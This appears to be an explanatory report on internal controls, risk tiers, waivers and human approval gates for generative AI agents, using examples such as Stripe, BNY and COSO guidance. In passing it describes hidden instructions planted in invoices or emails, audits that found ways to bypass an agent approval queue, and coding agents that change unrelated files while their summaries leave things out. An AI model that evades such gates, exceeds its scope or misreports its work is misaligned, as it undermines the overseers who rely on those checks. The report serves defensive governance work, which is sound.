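# Controls, exceptions and human review for generative AI in large organisations

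## What changes when AI runs hundreds of times a day

Generative AI is software that produces text, code or other content on request, usually with a large language model, which has learned statistical patterns from very large collections of text. Large organisations first adopted it mainly as a drafting aid. An employee asked for a summary or a letter, read the result, corrected it and decided whether to use it. Organisations did not have to design a separate check, because the employee already reviewed every draft.

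Many organisations now also run these models unattended. A chat message, a schedule or an incoming invoice starts the work. The software looks up records, calls other programs and then acts, for example by posting a transaction, answering a customer or changing code. Engineers call such a system an agent when the model works in a loop, using the result of each step to produce the next. An agent can run hundreds of times a day, which is too often for one employee to review its work as carefully as before.

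Companies have long used spending limits, second signatures, reconciliations and audits to control work that nobody watches item by item. Accountants call these measures internal control. Generative AI needs the same controls, but some of the assumptions behind them don't hold for it, and organisations disagree about where in the process to check its work.

The consequences of an AI failure depend on whether a person checks the output before it takes effect. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) contrast tools whose output a person approves first, and so can catch failures, with unattended systems, where the output is the final action and every failure takes effect. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be a useful assistant but, in their judgement, unacceptable when it runs unattended.

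### Stripe's coding agents

The payments company Stripe runs coding agents that it calls minions. According to Stripe's *Minions*, a two-part account by its engineers, a typical run starts with a Slack message and ends in a pull request (a proposed code change), without human steering in between. The trade publication InfoQ (2026) reported in March that minions were producing over 1,300 pull requests a week, or about 260 each working day, in code that supports more than $1 trillion of payments a year.

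Each run gets its own cloud machine, which holds Stripe's source code but has no access to real customer data or live services. Because a mistake stays inside that machine, Stripe lets the agent work there with full permissions and no confirmation prompts. The run alternates between steps done by the model, such as writing the change, and steps done by fixed code, such as checking for style problems and common mistakes. Stripe then runs the relevant tests from a collection of more than three million. If a test fails and no automatic fix exists, the agent gets one more attempt before the work goes back to the person who asked for it. A person reviews every change before it joins the main code.

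People at Stripe are still involved, but now at the end of the process. Isolation and automated tests do much of the checking that a programmer once did while working. This arrangement suits software well. As Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, programs can verify code and errors surface quickly, whereas in fields such as law only a qualified person can tell whether the output is right.

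Payments fall somewhere between the two. *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (Axios, 2025) reports on BNY, which uses that term for AI agents with their own logins and human managers. One of them repairs payments. Staff used to step in thousands of times a day to fix faults such as missing country codes and malformed addresses. According to Microsoft, which supplies the bank with AI tools, an agent now reads the supplier's address, uses a mapping service to work out whether "York" is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia, checks the country code and sends the corrected payment to a person for review.

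### The basic terms

A *run* is one complete execution of an AI task, from input to output or action. When an agent responds to a Slack message by opening a pull request, the whole process is one run, however many times the agent calls the model.

A *control* is a defined step, with an owner and a record, that prevents, detects or corrects a particular failure. "Staff must use AI responsibly" is not a control because it doesn't specify a failure or produce a record.

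An *approval gate* is a point where a run stops until an authorised person accepts or rejects what it proposes. Every minion's pull request goes through one, and so does every payment that BNY's agent repairs. The opposite is *automatic release*, where an output takes effect without a person having seen it. Customer-service chatbots usually work this way.

An *exception* is a run that is not allowed to complete automatically because a rule, a signal or a person has marked it for attention. One example is a Stripe branch that still fails its tests after the second attempt. Policy departments often use "exception" to mean formal, time-limited permission to depart from a control, but that permission is a *waiver*, and a run can be an exception without one.

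### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

Controls differ in when they act. In a process that pays suppliers, one of each kind might look like this:

- Preventive: the payment system refuses any bank account that is not on the approved supplier list.
- Detective: a nightly comparison of payments with purchase orders lists every mismatch.
- Corrective: the accounts team recovers a duplicate payment and repairs the matching rule that let it through.

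Authorities differ on whether corrective controls are a third type, alongside preventive and detective ones. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US federal government, sets the internal-control rules for federal agencies. Its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) put new emphasis on prevention. GAO divides controls into preventive and detective only, and treats correction as the action that has to follow detection. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026), from COSO, the committee behind a widely used framework for company controls, lists corrective controls separately. The separate label is useful in practice because an organisation that uses it has to name somebody to do the repair.

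The same activity can be a preventive or a detective control, depending on when it happens. A person who reads a payment before approving it is a preventive control, but becomes a detective one when reading a sample of yesterday's payments. GAO adds that the value of a detective control is limited by how quickly correction follows. Fast correction matters much more at high volume. At Stripe's rate, a fault found in a weekly check could already have affected more than a thousand changes.

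### Why generative AI strains ordinary automation controls

Organisations have for decades automated payments and record-keeping with software that follows fixed rules. They usually control this software by testing it on representative cases, locking the code, and testing again when somebody changes it. This works because a fixed program treats the same invoice the same way every time.

A language model may handle the same task differently each time it runs. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested six models on 19 office tasks, such as searching email or scheduling a meeting, and repeated each task ten times per model, for a total of 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always returned the same answer to the same request, so any difference between runs came from the model. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order, with an average similarity of 0.87 on a scale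 from 0 to 1. The details they filled in, such as search terms and dates, were less similar, at 0.69, and the final written answers matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

Agents were right 90.2% of the time where the sequence of tools they used was stable and 61.2% where it was not. Differences in the details they gave the tools did not predict failure, but that probably does not carry over to payments. A search for "alice" finds the same contact as a search for "Alice", whereas a different detail in a payment can mean the wrong amount or the wrong bank account.

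Yagubyan used models from 2024 and 2025, with a setting that leaves some randomness in the output. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released up to mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and turned the randomness setting to zero wherever a model allowed it. They ran each task five times and scored how consistently the agent succeeded or failed. An agent that succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task gets a consistency score of (2*p* − 1)² for that task. Five successes or five failures in five attempts score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Average scores were low across all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, so buying a more capable model does not by itself fix the problem. On the customer-service tasks, the most common breach of the rules was a wrong charge or refund, although the newest models broke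 the rules far less often overall.

Testing a control takes repeated runs, because a single pass shows only that the system can handle a case, not how often it does. *LLM Output Drift* (2025), a study of financial workflows, reports that fixing the random seed, the order of retrieved documents and the output format reduced variation between runs. Where variation remains, staff have to do extra checking. In the study's example, analysts must re-verify the AI's explanation of each mismatch between two sets of accounts.

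Errors are also harder to see. A conventional script tends to fail in ways that other software can detect, such as stopping, leaving a field blank or putting letters where a number belongs. A language model can fill the field with a plausible wrong value, so COSO advises treating its outputs as claims that need validation. In BNY's address example, "York, Australia" is a valid entry, but it is wrong if the supplier is in England. A check for missing or malformed fields would not catch the error, and a hurried reader might miss it too.

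An organisation may also not know when the system has changed. An employee can rewrite a prompt, the standing instruction to the model, in a minute, and may not think of it as changing software. But even small changes in wording can affect performance. When Rabanser and colleagues reworded instructions without altering their meaning, many models performed worse, though the latest ones were somewhat less affected. The vendor can also replace or update the model, and the customer can see little of what changed. In one case that COSO describes, a legal team used AI to find particular clauses in contracts, and a vendor's update to the text-recognition software made the results worse. The team reversed the update within 24 hours of noticing the problem, but it noticed through a quarterly check, so the fault could have been there for weeks.

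Finally, one fault can repeat across many runs. Ten clerks who process invoices make different mistakes and may well spot one another's, but agents that share a model and a prompt also share blind spots. Reid and colleagues warn that a single flaw can recur identically across a population of agents, causing them to fail together on a scale that a workforce of independent people would not. Because runs also vary, such a fault can be hard to notice. A badly worded prompt may cause an error in one run out of fifteen while the other fourteen look fine. A shared cause needs only one repair, provided that somebody sees enough of the errors together to recognise it.

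### An invented example: 400 supplier payments a day

An example with an invented company and figures helps to compare ways of checking. An AI assistant reads each supplier invoice, matches it to a purchase order and prepares the payment. It runs 400 times a day, and in 20 of those runs the amount is wrong, the money would go to the wrong account, or the company has already paid. To review a run properly, a person opens the invoice and the order and compares them with the proposed payment, which takes 6 minutes. One reviewer has 5 hours a day for this work, enough to check 50 runs.

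The reviewer can therefore examine one run in eight. If the reviewer picks the 50 items at random, they will include two or three of the 20 wrong payments on an average day, and the other 17 or 18 will go out unless something else stops them. The company can hire more reviewers, choose the 50 items better, use software for some of the reviewing, or make wrong payments less likely or less damaging.

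### Four views of where checking should happen

These options correspond roughly to four views. The first is that a person should approve every consequential output before it takes effect. The second is that routine runs should be released automatically, with people seeing only the exceptions. The third is that a *reviewer model*, an AI model or classifier that judges another model's output or proposed action, should do the routine review. The fourth is that fixed limits on what the system may do and what work it may take in should provide most of the control before any review begins.

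Most organisations combine several kinds of control. Stripe puts strict limits on the machine where an agent works and has a person review every change. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article written for Anthropic, which sells the coding agent involved, describes a different combination at the self-driving technology company Nuro. Nuro's engineers block the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete whole folders, and a classifier judges any other action the agent proposes. One engineer, Kai Zhou, left an agent running from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and found three pull requests in the morning, but he still reads each comment an agent writes on a colleague's code before it is posted.

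Organisations disagree about which of these parts to rely on most. Before adopting the classifier, Zhou built a prototype in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. Nuro's engineers disliked approving every step. Approval fatigue, the habit of clicking yes without looking properly, is a standard argument against having people review everything. At the payroll software company Gusto, by contrast, Vorwerck found an engineer who turns off the classifier's mode for work on live infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," he said.

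## How a principle becomes a control that can be tested

Wherever an organisation decides to check its AI, somebody has to be able to tell whether the checking works. Most AI policies include a sentence such as "AI outputs must be accurate". Suppose the company with the payment assistant adds a procedure to support it:

> The accounts team regularly reviews AI-prepared payments and escalates significant anomalies as appropriate.

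An auditor could not test a procedure that relies on words like "regularly" and "significant". "Regularly" could mean every hour or once a quarter, and nobody can say whether a $40 discrepancy is "significant". The team may do excellent work, but two auditors could examine the same month's work and reach opposite conclusions, and neither could show that the other was wrong.

### From "accurate" to one complete control

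The company first turns the principle into an objective for this use. For a supplier payment, "accurate" means that the company pays each valid invoice once, in the amount it owes, to the supplier's own account. The company also needs a way to measure success. For example, it might tolerate one duplicate payment a month out of about 8,000 payments. COSO expects organisations to rely increasingly on such tolerances, with separate limits for matters such as accuracy, data leakage and bias, because a single pass-or-fail test is poorly suited to a system whose output varies.

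The next step is to describe a failure scenario in enough detail that somebody could stage it. For example, a supplier emails an invoice, hears nothing and sends a scanned copy two weeks later. The assistant misreads one character of the invoice number, treats the copy as a new invoice and prepares a second payment. A scenario such as "the assistant makes a mistake" is too broad. Wrong amounts and wrong bank accounts need their own scenarios and controls.

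COSO also recommends asking whether generative AI is the right tool, since simpler software is more reliable for some jobs. Here the assistant can read the invoice, but an ordinary program can compare it with past payments. The complete control might look like this:

| Part | Control for duplicate payments |
|---|---|
| Control statement | Before releasing a payment, the payment system compares it with all payments to that supplier in the past 12 months. It holds any likely duplicate until a reviewer accepts or rejects it. |
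| Owner | The accounts payable manager, by name, with a named deputy. |
| Threshold | A likely duplicate has the same invoice number as an earlier payment, or an amount within 1% of it and an invoice date within 14 days of it. |
| Evidence | The invoice, the proposed payment, the earlier payments compared and the versions of the model, prompt and rule. For each held payment, also the reviewer's name, decision and reason. |
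| Test | Each month, internal audit puts 60 disguised duplicates through a copy of the system, which must hold all of them. Internal audit also searches the ledger for duplicates that the company really paid. |

The owner should be an individual. An opinion article in American Banker raises the question of whether a bank could tell its regulators, without first making a phone call, which individual, rather than which committee, answers for each AI agent in its critical processes. COSO says owners need the authority to make changes as well as responsibility for results.

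The 14-day threshold is a compromise. A 31-day threshold would also catch an invoice that a supplier reissues with a new date, but it would hold the rent and every other fixed monthly charge too. Each of those holds would be a *false alarm*, in which the system flags or blocks a sound run. At 6 minutes a review, ten false alarms take the reviewer an hour.

A test with too few cases can pass a control that misses duplicates. A control that misses one duplicate in 20 would still pass a ten-case test about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), but would pass a 60-case test less than 5% of the time. Ruling out a 1% miss rate with the same confidence would take about 300 cases. These figures assume that the disguised duplicates resemble real ones and that one miss does not make another more likely.

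Each test also has to start with the invoice itself, because the assistant may read the same smudged number differently from one run to the next. A tester who typed the correct number into the comparison program would check only the comparison and not whether the assistant read the invoice correctly.

### COSO's guidance on generative AI

COSO, in full the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, dates from 1985. Five professional bodies for accountants, internal auditors and finance executives sponsor it. It released its guidance on generative AI on 23 February 2026, according to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*. The guidance keeps the five components and 17 principles of COSO's 2013 framework for internal control and applies them to the new technology. For the payment assistant, the five components would cover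 the following:

- Control environment: the company decides who is responsible for the assistant, what staff may use it for and what training reviewers need.
- Risk assessment: staff work out what could go wrong, including fraud, such as an invoice with hidden instructions meant to manipulate the model. They repeat the exercise when something important changes.
- Control activities: these are the checks themselves, such as the one for duplicates.
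- Information and communication: reviewers can see why the system held a payment, and other departments hear about a rule change before it affects them.
- Monitoring activities: the company checks that the controls still work, for example by tracking how often staff reverse payments or overrule the system.

COSO advises treating AI outputs as claims. A payment prepared by the assistant amounts to a claim that the company owes this supplier this sum and has not yet paid it. The evidence for that claim has to come from elsewhere, such as the purchase order and the ledger. If the assistant also writes a paragraph explaining its match, that paragraph is another claim and does not support the match by itself. COSO recommends more human corroboration where an error would do more harm, spread faster or be harder to detect.

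The most distinctive part of the guidance is that it classifies AI by what it does. COSO considers that product names and vendors change too often to be a basis for controls, so it sets out eight capability types, each with an example of a failure and a fix.

| Capability type | What went wrong in COSO's example | What the team added |
|---|---|---|
| Data extraction | The AI misread the wording in a new contract template as "no discount". | Automatic flags for new templates and a quarterly accuracy review |
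| Data transformation | A carrier changed its data format, and fuel surcharges vanished from cost reports. | A nightly check for missing fields |
| Transaction processing | A wrong currency setting produced a flood of exceptions and delayed the month-end accounts by two days. | A check of exchange rates every morning |
| Workflow orchestration | Faulty "expertise" tags sent audit papers to a junior employee. | A second check before routing high-risk papers |
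| Judgement and forecasting | A cash forecast used payment terms from an old contract. | A rule that forecasts draw on a current, vetted contract store |
| Monitoring | The AI missed duplicate supplier records entered in a local currency format. | A step that converts currency fields to one format first |
| Retrieval and summary | A data feed stopped updating, and summaries left out a competitor's new product. | Freshness checks, backup feeds and human review |
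| Human–AI collaboration | A draft shareholder letter included unpublished forecasts. | A block on unpublished figures until investor relations validates them |

One system can belong to several types. The payment assistant extracts data from invoices and also processes transactions, so it needs controls for both. In seven of the eight examples, the problem started with a changed input, stale data or a wrong setting or label. COSO chose the examples for teaching, so the proportion is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice. Still, a reviewer who saw only the finished cash forecast would probably have noticed nothing odd.

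COSO arranges the work as a cycle of six steps:

1. Establish a governance structure, such as a committee from legal, compliance, IT, risk and the business.
2. List every use of generative AI, including tools that staff use without permission.
3. Assess the risks of each use.
4. Design controls and decide how to measure them.
5. Put the controls into operation and train the people involved.
6. Monitor the results, adapt, and return to the first step.

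COSO's sample inventory entry for a tool that reads invoices lists the tool's owner, purpose, data source, model and importance. The risk assessment covers personal information, the frequency of vendor updates and changes in invoice layouts. The resulting controls include human review of new layouts, monthly accuracy samples and agreed clearance times for the *exception queue*, the ordered list of flagged runs waiting for a reviewer.

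### What the other frameworks add

The *AI Risk Management Framework* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) covers risks to individuals and society as well as to the organisation using the AI. A company that thinks only about its own accounts might overlook the harm to a small supplier whose payment the assistant wrongly holds for a month. The framework is voluntary. NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023 and is now revising it. A companion profile from July 2024 helps organisations identify risks specific to generative AI and proposes actions to manage them. In April 2026 NIST published a concept note for another profile, on critical infrastructure.

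An outside body can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for AI management systems. The reference page *NIST AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)* on ai-era.pages.dev lists the standard as the certifiable complement to NIST's framework. A certificate may reassure a customer that a supplier manages its AI in an organised way, but it concerns the management system and doesn't replace testing whether the supplier's check for duplicate payments works.

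An organisation can find ideas for specific controls in a catalogue. Stanford Law School's *From Principles to Practice* describes a table of 48 controls, which is growing as the research continues. Each control has a domain, such as security or documentation, and a function. It is also linked to the principles it serves, so a user can trace a principle to a control and then to the evidence for it. Besides preventive, detective and corrective controls, the table includes directive controls, which tell people what to do, and compensating controls, which stand in for a missing one. Entries include a kill switch for agents and a limit on how fast and how widely an agent can act. The organisation still has to choose its own owners and thresholds.

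With so much advice available, a cautious company can easily set up too much governance. *Minimum Viable Governance for Generative AI* (van der Meulen, Jewer and Levallet, 2026), a briefing from MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR), describes how this happened at "FinCo", a global financial company, drawing on interviews with 17 of its leaders. After staff began experimenting with unapproved AI tools, FinCo introduced principles, a company-wide policy, review committees and a secure internal chat tool called FinGPT.

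The policy took close to a year, involved hundreds of people and was out of date by the time it was finished. Regional committees reviewed low- and medium-risk proposals monthly, and a corporate committee reviewed high-risk ones quarterly. One low-risk prototype, which used no sensitive data, took six months to get through review. Employees needed permission from both the legal team and a committee to use FinGPT, even though it blocked outgoing internet traffic, logged conversations and masked personal information. Frustrated teams went back to unapproved tools, which became more widespread than before.

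The briefing recommends "minimum viable governance", the least governance that manages risk effectively while leaving room to pursue opportunities. An organisation has too much governance when unapproved use grows and decisions take longer, and too little when incidents rise or gaps appear in its audit trail. Van der Meulen and colleagues therefore suggest tracking how long decisions take alongside the number of incidents. They also favour building controls into the tools. One healthcare organisation placed a program in front of its language models to log every interaction, look for invented content and filter out policy violations.

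FinCo's experience is good evidence that heavy governance can lead people to bypass it. It is weaker evidence that lighter governance is safe, because the briefing gives no incident figures for FinCo and its account stops at the board's demand for a redesign.

### Risk tiers

Organisations can sort uses of generative AI into *risk tiers*, based on possible harm and reversibility. The tier sets how much checking a run gets, so that not every use is treated like the most dangerous one. One highly regulated organisation that van der Meulen and colleagues studied had three tiers. High-risk projects went to a committee, medium-risk projects could proceed on platforms that already had controls, and teams with low-risk projects could go ahead on their own with approved tools. Staff assigned the tier from a simple form and later checked whether the risk had changed, since a small experiment can grow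 into something that many people depend on.

What an AI system has access to can matter more to its risk than how advanced it is. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, takes this view in a November framework for its examiners on "super intelligence", the US administration's current term for AI. A simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps to draft internal documents (OCC, 2026). The framework does not bind banks. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the factors that a bank might consider, including reversibility, financial impact and the scope of the system's permissions. Banks may reassess a use whenever it changes materially.

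Reversibility matters a lot for the payment assistant. If the company overpays a regular supplier, it can usually deduct the excess from the next invoice, but it may never recover money sent to a fraudster's account. The company might therefore put payments to existing accounts in the middle tier and changes to suppliers' bank details in the top tier, even though changing an account number is technically easier.

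OCC also suggests considering the degree of human oversight, which can lead to circular reasoning. A company might put a use in a low tier because a person reviews it, and then cut the review because the tier is low. It's safer to set the tier as if nobody reviewed the use, and then decide how much review it needs.

### Separation of duties and change control

Suppose the duplicate rule holds 40 payments a day and suppliers start to complain. If the accounts payable manager could change the rule alone, they could shrink the queue within a minute by cutting the window from 14 days to two. The manager might honestly believe the rule was too strict. A dishonest employee with the same access could loosen the rule, approve a false invoice and then restore it.

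For *separation of duties*, COSO recommends that people who can configure an AI system should not also have the authority to approve or review its outputs. In this company, the manager could propose a new window, the finance systems team would make the change, and the financial controller would approve it. The people who review held payments would have no access to the settings.

AI agents can break the separation of duties without anyone intending it. COSO warns that an AI system that routes work may create conflicts of duties, for instance by sending a payment for approval to the person who requested it. An agent's permissions need similar care, because an agent that can both edit supplier records and prepare payments has two powers that a well-run company would not give to one clerk.

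*Change control* means nobody changes a live system without testing, approval and a record. With generative AI, it has to cover prompts, thresholds and retrieval sources, which are the documents or databases the model retrieves information from. COSO treats these as controlled settings that need a version history and a way to restore the previous version.

A sensible-looking edit to a prompt can introduce errors. Suppose reviewers are tired of the assistant flagging invoices because a supplier's name is missing a comma, and somebody adds the instruction "Ignore minor differences in company names." The assistant raises fewer false alarms, but it now also treats Acme Ltd and Acme Holdings Ltd as the same supplier and matches one company's invoices to the other's orders.

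To catch this, the company could run the old and new prompts side by side on a fixed set of past invoices that includes companies with similar names. It should run each invoice several times because the assistant's answers vary. If the results are good, a second person approves the change, and staff check a larger sample than usual for the first week or two.

Some changes start outside the team that runs the assistant. The purchasing department may reorganise a folder of contracts without knowing that the assistant reads it, or the vendor may update the model. COSO suggests requiring vendors to give notice of changes or verifying the changes independently. The company could repeat its 60-duplicate test after every announced update, and the monthly test gives some protection against unannounced ones.

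This process would be excessive for a prompt that summarises internal meetings. The risk tier should determine how much testing a change needs and who approves it, or the company may end up with queues like FinCo's.

### Waivers

Sometimes a control cannot operate. If the link to the ledger fails three days before the end of the month, the payment system can't check for duplicates, but suppliers still expect their money. To pay them, the company needs a waiver, which is formal, time-limited permission to depart from a control.

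US bank regulators included a rule of this kind in their April 2026 guidance on models. According to *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, banks must generally validate a model before first using it, but may waive this for an urgent business need if they have appropriate compensating controls. The OCC excludes generative and agentic models from the guidance, but the same approach to waivers would suit generative AI.

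Whoever grants a waiver should be accountable for any harm it causes, and preferably should not be the person who needs it to meet a deadline. In the payment company, the accounts payable manager might request the waiver and the finance director might grant it. A higher risk tier would need a more senior approver.

The compensating control has to be something that staff can do. Checking all 400 daily payments by hand is unworkable, because at 6 minutes each the checks would take 40 hours a day, and the company has one reviewer with 5 hours. A realistic waiver would let the company release the 50 most urgent payments each day, after the reviewer has compared each one with the latest available copy of the ledger, and delay the others.

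The waiver also needs an expiry date, preferably one that the system enforces. Without it, an emergency measure can become normal practice unnoticed. COSO recommends expiry dates for suppression rules, which stop a monitoring system from raising a particular alert. The reasoning is similar, since an alert that is a nuisance now may later be the only warning of a real fault.

A register of waivers can show which rules need attention. If eight departments request the same waiver in one quarter, the rule probably does not suit the work. If one team renews a waiver for the sixth time, it has more likely put off repairing a system. A rule that has never needed a waiver may be a good one, or staff may be ignoring it, as FinCo's staff did when the official route was too slow. Senior managers also need to see these patterns. Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC framework includes control exceptions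 among the topics a bank's internal reports may cover.

### How far organisations have got, and the paperwork objection

Few organisations seem to have all of this in place. According to figures cited by Deloitte, 25% of organisations report a fully implemented AI governance programme and 21% have a mature governance model for autonomous agents. These figures depend heavily on what each organisation means by "fully implemented" and "mature", and Deloitte is a consultancy with its own governance framework to promote.

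*Generative Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Schmitt and Grauer, 2026), a study of eight organisations, helps to explain why progress is slow. It identifies five roles: the technology owner, the business owner, the knowledge owner, risk and compliance staff, and the end user. At first the business depends on engineers to build the AI, but later the engineers depend on knowledge owners, risk and compliance staff and end users to steer it. In the payment company, engineers could build the duplicate check, but only the accounts staff would know which suppliers legitimately send two identical invoices in the same week. The organisations coordinated these roles in three ways, which Schmitt and Grauer call AI business units, AI squads and an AI spine. Eight cases cannot show how common any of these arrangements is, but they suggest that a control owner will need help from people in several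 departments.

Critics object that controls tend to turn into paperwork. UK Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* illustrates this with an invented manager whose organisation requires her to check an AI tool's scores for job applicants. The scores and the reasons for them seem plausible, so she changes nothing, and the check becomes a "tick box" exercise. Terms of use in which employees promise to check their outputs create a record of consent but don't show that anyone did the checking. The toolkit also questions the value of such terms, partly because few people read them.

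The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, raised a more fundamental objection in an October 2025 submission to the White House, quoted by stateofai.pages.dev. It argued that because generative AI is not deterministic, supervisors should focus on managing risk and analysing outcomes instead of an "over-reliance on controls". The argument has some force, although banks have an interest in lighter supervision. Complete records don't guarantee correct outcomes, since a company can hold 400 of them for a day on which it made 20 wrong payments.

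But outcomes are hard to observe too. The company may discover a duplicate payment months later, or never if the supplier keeps quiet. Measuring outcomes also requires somebody to do the measuring, a limit that triggers action and a record of the result, which are the parts of a control. The monthly search of the ledger for duplicates is both an analysis of outcomes and a detective control.

COSO replies that documentation should be proportionate to the importance of the use and its exposure to regulation. It should show what the organisation evaluated, who approved it and when it changed, without recreating the burden that AI was supposed to remove. COSO describes the goal as "traceability, not paperwork." This is sensible, but each organisation has to judge what is proportionate, and FinCo's executives presumably considered their committees proportionate.

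One way to decide whether to keep a record is to ask what someone could do with it. If the company discovers a bad prompt, staff can use the stored version numbers to find every payment the assistant prepared with it. A reviewer's reason for accepting a held payment may help settle a dispute with the supplier or show that the threshold needs adjusting. A box marked "reviewed" helps with neither, so the company could probably stop recording it unless the law requires it.

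## The case for a person approving every consequential output

Supporters of human approval want a named person to decide whether to accept an output before it binds the organisation or does something irreversible. That person should understand the work and have the authority to refuse it. Supporters would agree that a box marked "reviewed" is little evidence that anyone made such a decision.

The clearest statements of this view come from software. *Code review in the age of AI*, a 2025 article from GitHub, which hosts much of the world's code, argues that developers will always "own the merge button", which adds a proposed change to the main code. When GitHub introduced pull requests in 2008, the button stayed off until at least one other developer had approved the change. Coding agents now submit their work for the same approval, and GitHub still holds the developer who presses the button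 accountable. GitHub also sells an AI reviewer and recommends using it first to catch typos and common bugs. It leaves people to weigh design trade-offs, mentor colleagues and decide whether to build a feature at all.

OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, from a non-profit body for software security, is stricter. It requires every AI-generated change to have a human owner and the explicit approval of a developer who has understood it, and approval by another AI does not count. Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, voted in August to make contributors responsible for understanding, reviewing and testing AI-assisted work (*General Resolution*, 2026). Voters preferred this to an outright ban by 287 to 115. The UK environment department, Defra, tells developers to keep a human approval step between a model and anything that writes to a database, runs a command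 or merges code. This is a security measure, because attackers can hide instructions in material that an AI reads, and no known defence fully stops such attacks.

In finance, BNY's payment repairs follow the same principle. The case may be even stronger in law, where software can check much less of the work.

### How an approval gate works

Suppose a supplier emails the payment company from the earlier example to say that it has changed banks. The assistant reads the email and proposes changing the supplier's account number. Fraudsters send emails like this too, so the company requires a person to approve every change of bank details.

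The system first stages the change, storing the proposal without touching the live supplier record. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the system saves a complete snapshot of the proposed action, sends it to a designated approver and suspends that piece of work while the agent continues with other tasks. After approval, the system carries out the saved action exactly. If the model generated the action again, the details might differ, and the company would then make a change that nobody had approved.

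The agent must also have no other route to the live record. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes building an approval queue for decisions that an agent had no permission to make. An audit later found ways to bypass the queue, including scripts that carried on when a required component was missing. Jarmak recommends testing a gate in a contained environment by rejecting actions, removing components and letting requests time out, then checking whether any action still went ahead.

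Next, the reviewer needs evidence. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises showing the action, the agent's reason for it, what will change and how to undo it. The agent's reason is the weakest of these, being only another claim. Jarmak's test for an explanation is whether it lets the reviewer check something that was previously out of reach or too expensive to check. For the change of bank details, the screen could show:

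- the supplier's original email, with the sender's full address
- the current and proposed account numbers, side by side
- every payment due to go to the new account in the next week
- the phone number the company already had for the supplier, so that the reviewer can call and ask
- how to reverse the change, and when the first payment will leave.

A summary might read "supplier has confirmed new bank details" and leave out that the sender's address was wrong by one letter. Similarly, coding agents routinely alter files unrelated to the request, and reviewers who concentrate on the request miss those changes. OWASP calls this the most common review failure with coding agents, and tells reviewers to go through every changed file instead of relying on the agent's description.

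Where practical, the reviewer should reach a judgement before seeing the assistant's recommendation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests that reviewers record their own view first, so that the system's answer does not anchor it. Jarmak cites a 2021 experiment with 199 participants in which measures that forced deliberate thought reduced overreliance on AI, while explanations had not. The measures did not eliminate overreliance, and participants liked the most effective ones least.

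A reviewer can easily work out what the company owes from an invoice and the order before seeing the assistant's figure. But nobody can write a 2,000-line code change before reviewing the agent's version, so the reviewer might instead first write down what the change should do and what it must leave alone.

The reviewer must be able to reject or amend the proposal. A rejection should include a reason, which the agent can pass on to whoever asked for the work. Amendments are trickier because a reviewer who corrects one digit of an account number has prepared that change, and nobody has checked the new number. Jarmak therefore calls for fresh approval whenever an edit alters what the approval covered.

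Finally, an approval should lapse if the facts change. If the supplier writes on Thursday that somebody hacked its email account, Tuesday's approval should no longer be valid. The system can compare the current record with the snapshot just before acting, and can give every approval an expiry time. It also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), such requests end or stay on hold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also lets the agent proceed with a safe default. Here the safe default is to keep the old account number, because a payment to a closed account, unlike one to a fraudster, normally comes back.

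### Approving an action, a plan or a result

An approval gate can cover each small action, a whole plan or the finished result. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 agent products and found that 15 ask users to approve individual operations while the agent works. This gives the user close control, but a single request to reorganise a program's login code can produce dozens of prompts, one for each file, command or call to another program. Each prompt also shows so little that a person could approve 20 steps that look harmless separately but together bypass a control.

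Approving a plan takes one decision, made while it is still easy to change course. But the agent may not follow the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. A plan to "pay this week's invoices and update supplier records where necessary" could also cover many changes of bank details. Plan approval is therefore safer when the plan sets limits that software enforces, and anything outside them goes back to the approver.

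With result approval, the reviewer sees all the related changes together, as in a pull request. This only works if nothing has taken effect yet. A code change does nothing until somebody merges it, but an agent that emails suppliers while resolving a query has already acted before the reviewer sees the result. Those emails need approval one by one, or a plan with tight limits.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590. One engineering manager asks his team to keep a written plan with the code, explaining the design and the reasons for it, so that a reviewer can check the code against what the team intended. Giving reviewers more context of this kind was one of the most popular remedies in the survey. Of those who answered, 26% put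 it among their two most helpful, almost level with having developers review their own work first.

### When a second approver helps

Defra requires a second reviewer for security-critical code. How much the second reviewer helps depends on how independent the two are. Suppose each reviewer misses one bad change in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss the same change only once in 25 (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If both rely on the same misleading summary, they may miss exactly the same changes, which would leave the miss rate at one in five.

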